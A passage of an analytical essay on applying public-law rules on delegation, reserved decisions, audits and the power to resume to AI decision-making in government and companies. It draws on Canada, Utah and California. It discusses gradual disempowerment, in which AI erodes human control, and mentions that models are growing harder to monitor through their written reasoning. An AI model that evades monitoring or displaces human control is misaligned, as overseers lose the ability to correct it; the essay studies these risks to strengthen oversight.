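Courts apply the rules on delegation, fettering and reasons after something has gone wrong. An institution can use them before it hands decisions to AI, by writing them into the terms of the delegation. A public body would still need legal authority to delegate. Public law mostly does not bind private institutions such as insurers or AI companies, but they can lose track of who decided what in the same ways, and they are free to adopt the same terms.

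Suppose the legislature has authorised Ms Reed's agency to use AI for hardship waivers. The Director could sign a delegation with eight terms, including reserved decisions and the power to resume. A reserved decision is one that a law or the institution's own rules require a human to make. The power to resume is the delegating body's right and practical ability to take back a decision and make it itself.

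| Term | What the Director might write | Legal rule behind it | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named holder | The head of the hardship team answers for every decision and can change any of them | *Carltona*: the minister answers for officials | Ms Reed has nobody to hold responsible |
| Scope | Waivers of debts up to £3,000, using one named system | Ultra vires; *Meroni* | The system takes on larger debts without anyone deciding that it should |
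| Guiding principles | Hardship means going without essentials; savings matter less for carers | The intelligible principle test | The supplier's training settles what hardship means |
| Reserved decisions | Only an officer may refuse a parent with a seriously ill child | *Adams*; *Bourgass* | The gravest refusals go out with the routine ones |
| Route to an exception | Any claimant can reach an officer with power to depart from the policy | *British Oxygen* | Nobody listens to "something new" |
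| Reasons and records | The agency keeps the file and the model version, and tests whether stated reasons are real | *Doody*; *Chenery* | A sensible letter hides an unlawful reason |
| Expiry date | The delegation ends after 12 months unless the Director renews it | *Ayr Harbour* | A trial becomes permanent by default |
| Power to resume | Officers can stop the system within a day and decide cases themselves | *Huth v Clarke*; the American rule that a private delegate stays subordinate | The Director keeps a right that nobody can use |

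Some of these legal parallels are loose. No English case requires a delegation to expire. *Ayr Harbour* only stops an authority from giving up a power permanently, and an expiry date is a practical way to avoid that. The intelligible principle test is very easy to pass, so the Director should aim for a much stricter standard.

The terms also depend on one another. Utah, which lets several companies' AI systems prescribe medicine under supervision, requires each prescription to carry a licensed physician's name. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the physician approves it "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the system. In the second case, the physician may never have heard of the patient. That can be acceptable, for the same reason that a minister may answer for a requisition they never saw. But the physician's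 name protects patients only if the physician can see how the protocol is working and change it. To do that, the physician needs records and time to read them.

A right of appeal does not guarantee that anyone can make an exception. In Australian aged care, an assessor enters findings about a person into a program, which determines the level of support. Relying on media reports, the independent MP Kate Chaney writes in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026) that neither the assessor nor a reviewer can override the result. A reviewer can only assess the person again and re-enter the answers. Chaney expected a similar tool in the disability scheme, where even the appeals tribunal could only order another assessment. Someone with an unusual need could therefore win every appeal and still receive the same level of support. Chaney accepts that such tools may improve consistency, and that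 they may run on fixed rules instead of AI.

Canada's record-keeping rules are the best model. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to obtain and safeguard every released version of proprietary software they use for automated decisions. They must also keep the right to test it and let outsiders audit it. An agency with those rights could rerun Ms Reed's file without the old investigation note. A supplier that offers its language model only over the internet is unlikely to hand over every version, so an agency would have to negotiate continued access to the old ones.

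### Caputo's proposal for AI companies

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) considers when people who govern AI, including staff at the companies that build it, should let AI systems make governance decisions. Nicholas Caputo, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares these people to Congress and the courts, which oversee agencies that know more than they do and may not share their aims. He draws five lessons from American administrative law.

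Overseers can trade an agency's capability against their control of it. If they intervene too often, they lose the benefit of its expertise, and if they never intervene, the agency may pursue its own aims. The Supreme Court shifted this balance in 2024, when it stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes that empower them because it concluded that deference gave agencies too much autonomy. Caputo thinks AI governance faces the same trade-off but lacks the tools to adjust it.

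Second, people should delegate to AI for specific and limited purposes, and perhaps should not delegate some matters at all. Caputo suggests that these might include critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI. Humans should design the rules for such matters, or let AI design them only under significant human instruction and oversight.

Procedure can also partly make up for an overseer's ignorance. A judge who cannot tell whether an agency got the chemistry right can still check that it gave reasons and considered the whole record. Caputo would hold AI systems to similar requirements, and suggests that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, and monitoring of models' written reasoning could give people a better guarantee than they have with human agencies.

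The fourth lesson is that an AI system that makes governance decisions should have to consider and address human comments. American agencies invite public comments on proposed rules, partly because the people affected know things that officials don't. Finally, relying on someone else's greater competence can be reasonable. Congress could not do all its agencies' work and remain a representative legislature. Caputo expects AI to be part of the solution to the problems it creates.

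Caputo then considers three decisions inside AI companies. One is setting the threshold for when to evaluate a system's risks comprehensively. If people gave it clear enough guidance, an AI system could do the research and propose a threshold, but an accountable human might still have to accept or reject the proposal. This is in slight tension with the suggestion that critical risk thresholds may be unfit to delegate. The human's final say resolves that tension only if that person could realistically reject the proposal.

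Companies also have to allocate red-teaming resources, the people and time they devote to finding weaknesses in their own systems by attacking them. An AI system might allocate these better than managers, because it can combine far more data and may not share their preconceptions about where the danger lies. Caputo would require the system to explain its allocation and humans to approve "huge shifts".

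The last decision is how much computing power each user gets. ChatGPT already uses a router to make some of these choices. If access to computing power becomes essential, users may need enforceable rights when a company or government limits it, much as benefit claimants have procedural rights now.

Caputo calls the analysis preliminary. Both fields are changing quickly, administrative law does not fit many AI governance problems, and somebody still has to turn the lessons into rules for deciding when to delegate.

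A rule that humans must approve huge shifts could miss gradual ones. If an AI system moved 3% of the remaining biology testing hours to other subjects each month, no single change would look huge, but biology would lose about 31% of its hours in a year. A company could prevent this by measuring every change against the last allocation that a human approved. Replacing the outside reviewer would be harder. Congress and the courts are separate from the agencies they oversee, whereas a company's managers would write the delegation, benefit from faster decisions and judge the results. Caputo's hope for monitoring written reasoning also looks weaker since OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute found that models are becoming harder to monitor that way.

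### Choosing which decisions to reserve

Canada's federal government uses an impact score to determine which decisions a human must make. Before a department uses an automated system, it must assign the system one of four impact levels. Level I decisions have little effect, usually brief and reversible, while Level IV decisions have very large and irreversible effects. A system may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. In the 2023 text of the Directive, a Level III system also needed approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

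These rules apply even when an officer signs the decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, they cover recommendations, scores and even summaries that an officer reads before deciding. They do not cover simple calculations or clear legal criteria such as a minimum age. They also do not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency or national security systems.

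The score comes from a questionnaire described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points, and a system that scores more than half of those points reaches Level III. But if a department earns at least 80% of the separate points for consultation and safeguards, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The deduction would take a system with 99 points (59%) down to about 84, just under half. The system would then drop from Level III to Level II and no longer need a human to make the final decision.

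Good safeguards make a system less risky, so the deduction is reasonable as a measure of risk. But it does not answer the objection in *Barnard*, which concerned who made the decision, not how well it was made. More oddly, the method requires a department that doesn't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score, so ignorance can lower a system's level.

In *Accountable Automated Decision-making* (2023), the Canadian law professor Paul Daly identified further weaknesses in the Directive. He argued that Australia's Robodebt scheme might not have counted as high-impact under it, because officials could reverse the debts. He also objected that the Directive did not deal with subdelegation or with officials' tendency to defer to machines, and that it had no sanctions. His point about sanctions is slightly too strong, because the 2023 text let the Treasury Board respond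 to breaches with any measure that federal financial law allows, though this would do little for a claimant.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes allowing staff to override a system's decisions at every level and requiring departments to document each override. An auditor could then see whether officers ever disagree with the system.

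California instead reserved one specific kind of decision for clinicians. Under California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), known as the Physicians Make Decisions Act, only a licensed physician or another clinician competent in the specific issues may deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. The Act has applied to health insurers since 1 January 2025, according to Cohen Healthcare Law's *California’s “Physicians Make Decisions Act” Regulates the Use of AI*. Earlier law already gave these decisions to clinicians, as a California State Assembly analysis noted, so the Act mainly clarified that software could not replace them.

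An insurer cannot lower this requirement by filling in a questionnaire well. But a list protects people only in the situations its drafters thought of, while Canada's questionnaire applies even to systems that officials had not imagined when they wrote it. An agency could use both, with a short list of decisions that it may not hand to AI whatever their score, and a scoring method for the rest.

California's restriction is also one-sided, because it covers only decisions that leave the patient worse off. A benefits agency could copy it by letting AI grant waivers while officers make every refusal. Claimants with simple cases would get their answer at once, and nobody would lose money without a human decision. But officers would see only the cases the system had not granted. Daly describes a similar arrangement in Canadian immigration, where a system approves the eligibility of simple visitor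 applications and officers handle the others. Officers who know the easy files have gone elsewhere may begin each remaining file with suspicion. The agency could reduce this effect by mixing in some unmarked files that the system would have granted.

If an agreement doesn't state in writing which decisions are reserved for humans, the parties may end up arguing about what they had assumed. In *LaPaglia v Valve*, a consumer who had lost an arbitration against Valve, which runs the online game shop Steam, petitioned a federal court in California in 2025 to set the award aside, alleging that the arbitrator had let AI decide the case. The petition cited statements in the award that allegedly had no basis in the evidence, the arbitrator's remark about having used ChatGPT to write an article, and ChatGPT's opinion that one passage looked machine-written. This evidence is weak, because human arbitrators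 also misremember testimony and a chatbot's guess about who wrote a paragraph is very unreliable.

The legal argument is stronger than the evidence. An arbitrator's power comes only from the parties' agreement, so if they agreed to a human's judgment, an arbitrator who hands the decision to AI exceeds that power. This resembles the public-law rule against unauthorised delegation. Parties who care about this would do better to specify in writing which parts of the work the arbitrator must do personally, and to require disclosure of any AI use, than to search the award's prose for signs of AI.

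### Review that loosens with experience

Utah has put several of the eight terms into contracts. In a pilot that began in October 2026, AI from Nolla Health diagnoses mild acne and prescribes topical treatments. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

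The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is a 12-month contract that covers only the services in the company's approved proposal. Any change to that proposal requires a document signed by all the parties. The company may not use its terms of service to exclude liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. Across the prescribing pilots, the system must stop and hand over to a person if, for example, a condition seems to be worsening or the patient's records don't match. Patients can ask for a human without giving a reason. The state also tries to write the agreements so that a company gains nothing by handing over fewer cases, which few public bodies seem to have thought of.

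If the physician found no errors among 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 500 patients without an error, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 would have a 90% chance of not appearing among the first 100 and a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. This much checking may be enough for acne cream, which a patient can stop using, but it would be far too little for decisions about whether a family can pay its rent.

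The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that pilots advance based on evidence, not on a schedule, and that a system must ordinarily reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it. Agreement is good evidence if the clinicians reach their own view before they see the system's answer, but otherwise some of the agreement may reflect deference to the system.

An earlier pilot shows why it matters what the count includes. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, and at first its system could work without prior review once it had filled 250 prescriptions in total. In principle, it could have qualified on one type of drug and then renewed others that no physician had checked. The state changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines. After those 250, physicians check a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's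 *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the Doctronic pilot as a whole and urged the state to suspend it at once. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that every renewal calls for clinical judgment, because a doctor has to look for side effects and new drug interactions. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), issued the next day. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) argued that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

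The board's complaint about timing is hard to answer. Caputo supports public participation because outsiders know things the decision-maker doesn't, and the state had a panel of medical professionals available before launch. The state now presents proposals to a working group of the board before approving them. The complaint about occasional review is weaker. Continuous review of every case would remove most of the benefit of automation, and a physician may find more errors by checking 30 well-chosen prescriptions than by signing 3,000.

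### Twenty-four minutes a case

Whether officers can review cases properly depends largely on how much time they have for each one. Suppose three officers at Ms Reed's agency have 4,800 working hours a year between them and receive 12,000 hardship requests. That gives them 24 minutes a case, enough to read the file, make a phone call and write a reason.

The agency then introduces an AI system and takes on other offices' requests, and now handles 120,000 a year with the same three officers. If an officer must approve every decision, each case gets 2.4 minutes. The rule that a human makes the final decision still applies, but 2.4 minutes is rarely long enough to find a reason to disagree with the system.

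The Director could instead reserve one case in ten for the officers. They would again have 24 minutes for each of 12,000 cases, and the system would decide the other 108,000 alone. The Director would probably supervise those through random audits, which find common errors much better than rare ones.

Suppose the officers audit 300 decisions. If an error affects 2% of cases, the chance that none of the 300 contains it is 0.98^300, or about 0.2%, so the audit will almost surely find it. If the error affects one case in 1,000, that chance rises to about 74%, and the audit will probably miss it. Among 120,000 requests, that error would affect about 120 people.

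To have a 95% chance of finding even one such case, the officers would have to examine about 3,000 decisions. At 24 minutes each, that would take 1,200 hours, a quarter of their working year. These figures also depend on the officers recognising the error whenever they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance that they miss it in an audit of 300 decisions rises from 74% to 86%.

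Random audits can miss errors in exceptional cases because those cases are rare. Parents in Ms Reed's position may make up only one in 1,000 claimants. A system could treat nearly all of them wrongly and still pass a random audit year after year, with an excellent overall accuracy rate.

Complaints would find the problem sooner. A random audit of 300 cases would include an average of 0.3 mistaken cases. If only ten of the 120 people affected asked for an officer, the agency would have ten examples of the same fault, provided that one person saw them all. An agency that sends each complaint to whoever is free, or back through the system, would lose this advantage. It also helps if the refusal letter gives the telephone number of an officer with the power to change the result, since many people will not search for it.

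The Director could also audit the cases most likely to go wrong. Suppose the 120 mistakes all fall among 1,000 claimants with a seriously ill child. About one in eight of those files contains the error, so an audit of 30 of them has a 98% chance of finding it. But somebody must first suspect that these families are at risk. An officer who has decided many such cases would probably think of them at once, but one who has spent three years approving the system's work might not.

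### Whether people can take the work back

Under *Huth v Clarke*, the Director keeps the legal right to resume a decision even if it goes unused, but the officers might lose the ability to exercise it. The best-known recent evidence on whether disuse erodes such ability comes from medicine.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland where doctors examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

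The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

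The study cannot prove that the AI caused the decline. The researchers looked back at existing records and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. The centres became busier, with 1,382 examinations in the later period against 795 in the earlier one, and hurried doctors may find less. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is below the earlier rate without it. If only unaided skill had declined, the rate with AI should not have been this low. Workload or a different mix of patients may therefore explain part of the fall. Three months is also too short to distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a lapse of attention.

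Deciding hardship cases differs from spotting growths on a screen. Judgment about savings and lost pay might fade more slowly, but an agency would find the loss much harder to notice because it has no measure like the adenoma detection rate. The Polish result is best treated as a warning that skill can decline quickly, even among experts who still do part of the work unaided, and a good reason to measure that skill.

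If patients do better with an AI, that is a fair argument for a hospital to leave it switched on rather than make staff do routine work merely to preserve their skills. The same argument applies to an agency whose system decides hardship cases better than its officers do. But the agency still needs officers who can decide these cases themselves if an audit uncovers the error about sick children, a court rules the system unlawful, or the supplier withdraws the model. It also needs their skill to tell whether the system still decides better than they do.

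Regular practice would not take much of the officers' time. If each of the three officers decided five requests a week without AI for 46 weeks a year, they would decide 690 cases. At 24 minutes each, this would take 276 hours, or just under 6% of their working time. The agency could run the same files through the system and have someone compare the results without knowing which were the system's. This would show whether the officers' decisions were getting worse, and sometimes whether the system's were.

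Even if practice preserved all the officers' skill, they could not take over the system's work. The agency now receives about 2,300 requests a week, and three officers spending 24 minutes per request can decide about 230. Utah can end one of its pilots at any time because doctors elsewhere in the state still treat acne and renew prescriptions, but an agency that has automated all its hardship decisions has no such reserve of people.

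The 2023 Canadian Directive required continuity plans in case higher-impact systems became unavailable, although the changes proposed in 2024 left that requirement out. A realistic plan for the agency would name the staff it could borrow, the cases they would take first, and what would happen to everyone else in the meantime. Three officers cannot decide 2,300 requests a week, but the Director can stop collecting the debts until someone has decided the requests.

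## Whether these limits would prevent gradual disempowerment

The Director's delegation covers one agency and one kind of decision. A government could run thousands of AI systems on the same terms, and even if every official complied, people might still lose influence over how they live and who governs them. The best-known account of how this could happen is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025).

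### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues observe that governments, markets and cultures broadly give people what they want, though far from completely. They see two causes. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or refusing to buy. The systems also depend on people. A government, for instance, needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to run its offices. This dependence may do more than voting to keep governments responsive to people, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

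AI could weaken that need. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, who then take less part in politics, and they can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might come to resemble them. Officials and soldiers also restrain a government because they can refuse orders. If a minister told Ms Reed's agency to turn down every carer, some hardship officers would stall, leak the instruction or resign, but an obedient model would apply it overnight.

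The argument about the economy is similar. For more than a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Businesses mostly make what people want because people earn the money. If AI did most of the work, people would have less to spend, and businesses would have less reason to serve them. In culture, ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities. Ideas that AI systems create and pass to one another would not be limited in this way.

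Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy government would correct a bad economy, or the reverse. Influence between systems can do harm as easily as good, as when the tobacco industry used its money to shape both law and public attitudes. Fixing one system can also move the problem to another. If the state supports everyone who loses work to automation, they come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on their taxes. Similar incentives also operate everywhere, because a company or country that keeps slow human oversight risks losing to one that doesn't.

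Neither outcome of gradual disempowerment requires an AI system to disobey anyone. In the milder one, people are richer and safer and still hold elections, but politicians ask AI systems what laws to pass and even what the law is. In the worse one, people cannot secure land, energy or food.

### Critics and later work

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this account feedback loops only make matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička instead expects people to organise, countries to take different paths and some trends to reverse, and thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

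Some evidence already supports this view. Utah's medical board complained about AI prescribing, and the state changed how it approves pilots. Campaigners in South Africa challenged the automated checks on the distress grant in court and won the first ruling. But the board could complain and the campaigners could sue because their governments still needed doctors and still obeyed judges. Kulveit and colleagues claim that this kind of leverage declines as AI spreads, so resistance in 2026 is weak evidence of how well people could resist after AI has taken over most human work.

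Another criticism is that some people would keep power. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power if AI-run companies kept paying them, and expected power to concentrate among a few people. Another doubted that gradual disempowerment would happen if each AI system reliably did what its user wanted, since people could ask their systems where events were heading and act on the answer.

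This disagreement matters a great deal to a forecaster but less to Ms Reed, who would have no say either way. It also affects how useful public law might be. Courts developed the rules on delegation and excess of power to restrain people who take more authority than the law gives them, as the humanities grants case shows. Those rules are much less effective against a loss of influence that benefits nobody in particular.

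*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption about how well institutions serve people today. If institutions serve people less well than they assume, the feedback that is supposed to correct those institutions may already be too weak for reforms to rely on. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, calls the problem potentially very important but its likelihood very uncertain. Its reasons for doubt include that advanced AI might help people solve the problem, and that a future under benevolent AI control might not be a catastrophe.

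Later work has defined disempowerment more precisely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models in practice, distinguishes it from deference. Relying on a model is not a loss in itself, but becomes one when it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or value judgments that are not really their own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does not count dependence on AI, or a period without control, as permanent disempowerment if people still have a realistic means of restoring their influence. Lawyers want a power to resume delegated authority to provide a similar means.

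### The legal case in five premises

The argument that public law could prevent gradual disempowerment needs all five of these premises:

1. People lose control through many separate transfers of judgment.
2. Each transfer passes through an identifiable person or body with authority over it.
3. The law can allow each transfer only on condition that people keep control.
4. The control they keep is real.
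5. Someone enforces the condition.

Much of the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe involves no transfer of judgment that public law would recognise. When a company replaces its accountants with software, no official delegates anything. If enough companies do the same, accountants lose their wages, their ability to strike and some of their importance as taxpayers. The Director might still decide every hardship case in person, even if the state no longer needed the applicants.

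A defender of the legal model can answer that people would use government to repair such losses, by taxing AI profits or guaranteeing an income. Keeping human judgment in government becomes more important as wages and strikes give people less influence. This is a good reason to protect public decisions, but it does not establish the premise, because reserving decisions for humans would keep these remedies available without giving a government any motive to use them.

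Even inside government, AI can gain influence without anyone authorising it. Suppose 500 officials in different departments each ask the same language model how to word a new rule. Each official considers the answer properly, so none has acted under dictation, but the model's answers have shifted all 500 drafts in the same direction. An official may also not know that a model was involved. The acting head of the humanities endowment did not realise that ChatGPT had written the reasons in the spreadsheets he received.

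The law partly addresses this, because it can hold somebody responsible without a signed authorisation. Since the statute names the Director, an agency cannot defend a refusal to Ms Reed by saying that nobody approved the software behind it, and the lack of approval makes its position worse. But this works only for final decisions that a statute assigns to someone. Statutes rarely specify who must draft the options, summarise the evidence or choose which problems reach the minister's desk, and that work carries a great deal of influence.

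### What legislatures can give away

The UK Parliament can lift almost any limit described so far by passing an Act. It has already let computers make benefits decisions, and Australia's disability bill would let a computer supply a state of mind. A government can also openly put an AI system in high office. According to *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, by a co-author of the original paper, Albania has appointed an AI called Diella as a minister. Its government built Diella with Microsoft, using OpenAI's models. Diella had previously helped citizens use online services.

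Some countries do limit their legislatures. The American private nondelegation doctrine binds Congress, and France's Constitutional Council requires agencies to master the algorithms they use. Constitutional limits like these are hard to change, which is a strength if the legislature is careless but a serious fault if the judges are wrong about what AI should do. Where no such limit exists, requiring a statute still forces a government to propose the transfer in public and lets a later legislature repeal it. Chaney could read the disability bill and introduce a rival one, but nobody could have done so if the transfer had been made through a setting in office software.

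That protection assumes that legislators understand what they are voting on. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI to draft statutes and explain existing ones, and worry that the law could become too complex for people to follow unaided. If nearly all members ask the same model whether a bill on AI delegation is safe, their vote adds little independent judgment to the model's, even if the answer is excellent.

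### Control that exists only on paper

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, describes how people could keep formal control of an institution after losing real control. The institution treats human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and works around it. People lose expertise and standing because they no longer do the work, which makes the next workaround look even more sensible. Eventually they still have their votes and titles but can no longer contest the AI systems' decisions.

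An agency may also have a reason to keep a person with no meaningful control in the decision chain, since that person can absorb the liability. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against this arrangement, which researchers call a moral crumple zone. An officer with 2.4 minutes for each file is in that position.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests adding "cognitive friction", effort that a reviewer must make before approving anything. Officers might, for example, have to write down their own answer before they see the system's. An agency could go further and switch the system off for one unannounced day each quarter, to see who decides the cases, how long they take and what goes wrong. Nobody needs to understand a model to run that test, so it should remain useful even if models become much harder to monitor. The test fails for work that people can't do themselves, such as screening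 millions of payments a day for fraud. In those cases, the agency can only prepare to do less of the work.

Real control is therefore possible, but a legal rule does not automatically produce it. An agency can comply with a statute that requires "human oversight" by doing very little. Token compliance would be much harder if the statute required the agency to publish the results of four shutdown days a year.

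### Courts that see one case at a time

Suppose the agency's system wrongly refuses 120 parents of seriously ill children each year. A court case costs far more than most of their debts. If one wronged parent in a thousand applied for judicial review, the courts would receive about one such case every eight years. The agency might then waive that parent's debt, which would usually end the claim before a judge examined the system.

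Sales acknowledges that judicial review is built mainly around individual justice. The Administrative Court, which hears most judicial reviews in England, has no formal process for examining a group of claims that involve the same algorithm. He suggests that courts could use pilot cases or group litigation techniques to bring such claims together.

A broader approach would let a court review the whole system at once. The Court of Appeal did something like this in *Detention Action* (2015), when it held that the fast-track procedure for asylum appeals was structurally unfair. But the UK Supreme Court discouraged the approach in *R (A) v Home Secretary* (2021), in a joint judgment by Sales and Lord Burnett. A convicted sex offender had challenged official guidance on when the police could disclose a person's record to a member of the public.

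The court held that a judge reviewing a policy should ask whether officials can operate it lawfully. The policy is unlawful if it imposes requirements that will clearly lead to unlawful treatment in "a material and identifiable number of cases". A risk of unfairness is not enough, because the law has no measure of how much risk is too much. The court also thought that judges were badly equipped to do statistical exercises, and that running administrative systems was the government's job.

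This test works better for older, rule-based programs than for newer systems such as language models. If a program refuses everyone with more than £1,000 in savings, a judge can read the rule and identify in advance the people whose circumstances nobody will consider. If a language model is told to consider every case fairly but mistreats one group of parents, nothing in its instructions requires the mistreatment. The only proof is statistical, and the Supreme Court wanted to avoid relying on that kind of proof.

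Its caution was reasonable for guidance that thousands of police officers would interpret separately. With a model, judges could learn from test runs how many refusals are wrong, but they would still have to decide how many wrong refusals are acceptable.

To address this problem, Sales suggests that where there are signs of a systemic fault, a court could require the agency to explain how its system works and what results it produces beyond the claimant's own case, because the agency holds that information. He also mentions sending such cases to a commission of technical experts, and thinks courts should be more willing to extend the three-month time limit. Requiring the agency to explain would probably help most, though a claimant would still first need some sign of a wider fault.

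By the time a court finds the system unlawful, the system may have decided thousands of other cases in the same way. Judges have said that the law must prevail even if chaos results, but Sales finds it hard to identify a case in which a court ordered a remedy it expected to cause chaos. He suggests orders that give an agency time to repair a generally effective system instead of scrapping it. That would be sensible for future claimants, but a parent who repaid £1,840 three years earlier might get nothing.

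Ombudsmen and auditors can do some of the enforcing. Australia's Ombudsman examined the automatic cancellation of benefits as a whole, without waiting for one of the 964 people affected to sue. An ombudsman or auditor can look at every case and hire statisticians. But these bodies can often only make recommendations, so somebody may still have to take an agency to court if it ignores them.

### One good year

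American law is a long-running test of whether judges will enforce a limit on delegation that governments find inconvenient. Congress may not, in principle, give away its power to make law, yet it has created a large system of agencies that make detailed rules on subjects from air pollution to share trading.

The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for delegating too much power to the executive in only one year, 1935. Edwards (2016), in *Who's Exercising What Power*, quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's joke that the rule against such delegation had "one good year, and 211 bad ones". Both 1935 cases involved a law from the New Deal, President Roosevelt's economic recovery programme. In *Panama Refining*, the Court objected that Congress had given the president power over oil shipments without stating any policy for its use. In *Schechter Poultry*, it rejected a power to approve codes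 of conduct for whole industries, which Justice Cardozo called "delegation running riot". *Carter Coal*, a year later, concerned delegation to private producers.

Federal courts and state supreme courts rejected most nondelegation challenges between the country's founding and 1940, although many lawyers believe the rule was strong before the New Deal and collapsed afterwards. *The Myth of the Nondelegation Doctrine*, by Whittington and Iuliano, covers 2,506 challenges from that period. Courts struck down all or part of a statutory provision in 421 of them, or about 17%. Challengers won 18% of the state cases and 12% of the federal ones, and federal judges rejected every challenge they heard before 1880.

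| Who received the power | Share of cases before 1880 | Share of cases after 1880 | Share struck down, all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies | 3% | 52% | 13% |
| Local governments | 27% | 24% | 15% |
| Voters | 47% | 8% | 17% |
| Chief executives | 6% | 5% | 20% |
| Judges | 15% | 13% | 21% |
| Others, including private companies | 2% | 10% | 29% |

Delegations to agencies grew from a tiny share of the cases to more than half, and courts struck them down less often than any other kind. Challenges multiplied after 1900, but apart from a brief surge in the early 1930s, the number that succeeded barely rose. Oregon's supreme court, for instance, let a state board set all the standards for licensing barbers. Maine's let a commission regulate fisheries, and objected only when the legislature allowed the commission's rules to override statutes.

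Whittington and Iuliano conclude that the rule never seriously constrained the growth of agencies. A failure rate of one in six is not trivial, though, and the survey cannot include statutes that legislators narrowed for fear of losing in court. Even so, the trend supports their conclusion. Courts struck down 30% of challenged delegations of regulatory power before 1880 and only 16% afterwards, when governments used such delegations far more.

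On one reading, the limit failed. Judges kept repeating the principle while approving nearly everything government said it needed. According to Whittington and Iuliano, judges never developed a workable way to tell a legislature that abdicates its power from one that leaves necessary details to others. A rule that some decisions are "too important" to give to AI could fail the same way, because every agency would have a good practical reason to exempt its own decisions.

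Froomkin, in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Structure of the Executive*, argues instead that the doctrine exists to stop lawmaking power from collecting in the president's hands, and that the two decisions of 1935 achieved this. Congress afterwards gave power to specialised agencies, each with a limited subject and procedures to follow. Froomkin therefore sees the large number of agencies as a sign that the doctrine worked.

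The survey modestly supports this reading, because courts were harder on delegations to chief executives than on delegations to agencies. Most of the cases came from the states, though, and so would have involved governors more than presidents. States had also been creating regulatory commissions since the 1870s, long before the Supreme Court's decisions, so the rule cannot explain the whole pattern, and legislatures had other reasons to prefer specialists.

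The better explanation is that other controls made broad delegation tolerable and limited the damage from weak enforcement of one rule. Congress could cut an agency's budget or abolish it, voters could replace the president, and courts could demand reasons even when they accepted the delegation itself. The thousands of people who worked in agencies could also object, leak or resign.

The controls that made up for the weak rule are less reassuring for AI, because they depended on people whose work AI may now take over. Spreading power among forty agencies also gives no protection if all forty use the same model and share its bias.

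Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron raised a related problem of legitimacy in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). Legislatures give agencies wide powers because agencies have expertise and can respond quickly to new conditions. An agency that leaves its decisions to software its officials don't understand gives up the qualities that justified its powers. Calo and Citron would let agencies adopt tools that strengthen those qualities.

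Their point about expertise was stronger in 2021, when many of the disputed systems produced results that nobody could defend. A current model may well know more about hardship law than a new officer does, but it does not follow that the agency should hold the power. If the expertise belongs to a supplier, the legislature could reasonably ask why it is paying an agency to act as an intermediary. The answer has to be that the agency can direct the supplier and take responsibility for the result.

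The table also shows that courts were strictest with the mixed group of recipients that included private companies and neighbouring property owners. Edwards argues that judges should examine who receives a power as well as how much guidance comes with it, partly because the guidance test has proved hard to enforce. A rule about who may decide is easier to apply than a rule about how much discretion is too much. This evidence suggests that courts would be more likely to enforce a short list of decisions that only a named official may make than a general ban on excessive delegation to AI.

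### What it costs to keep people deciding

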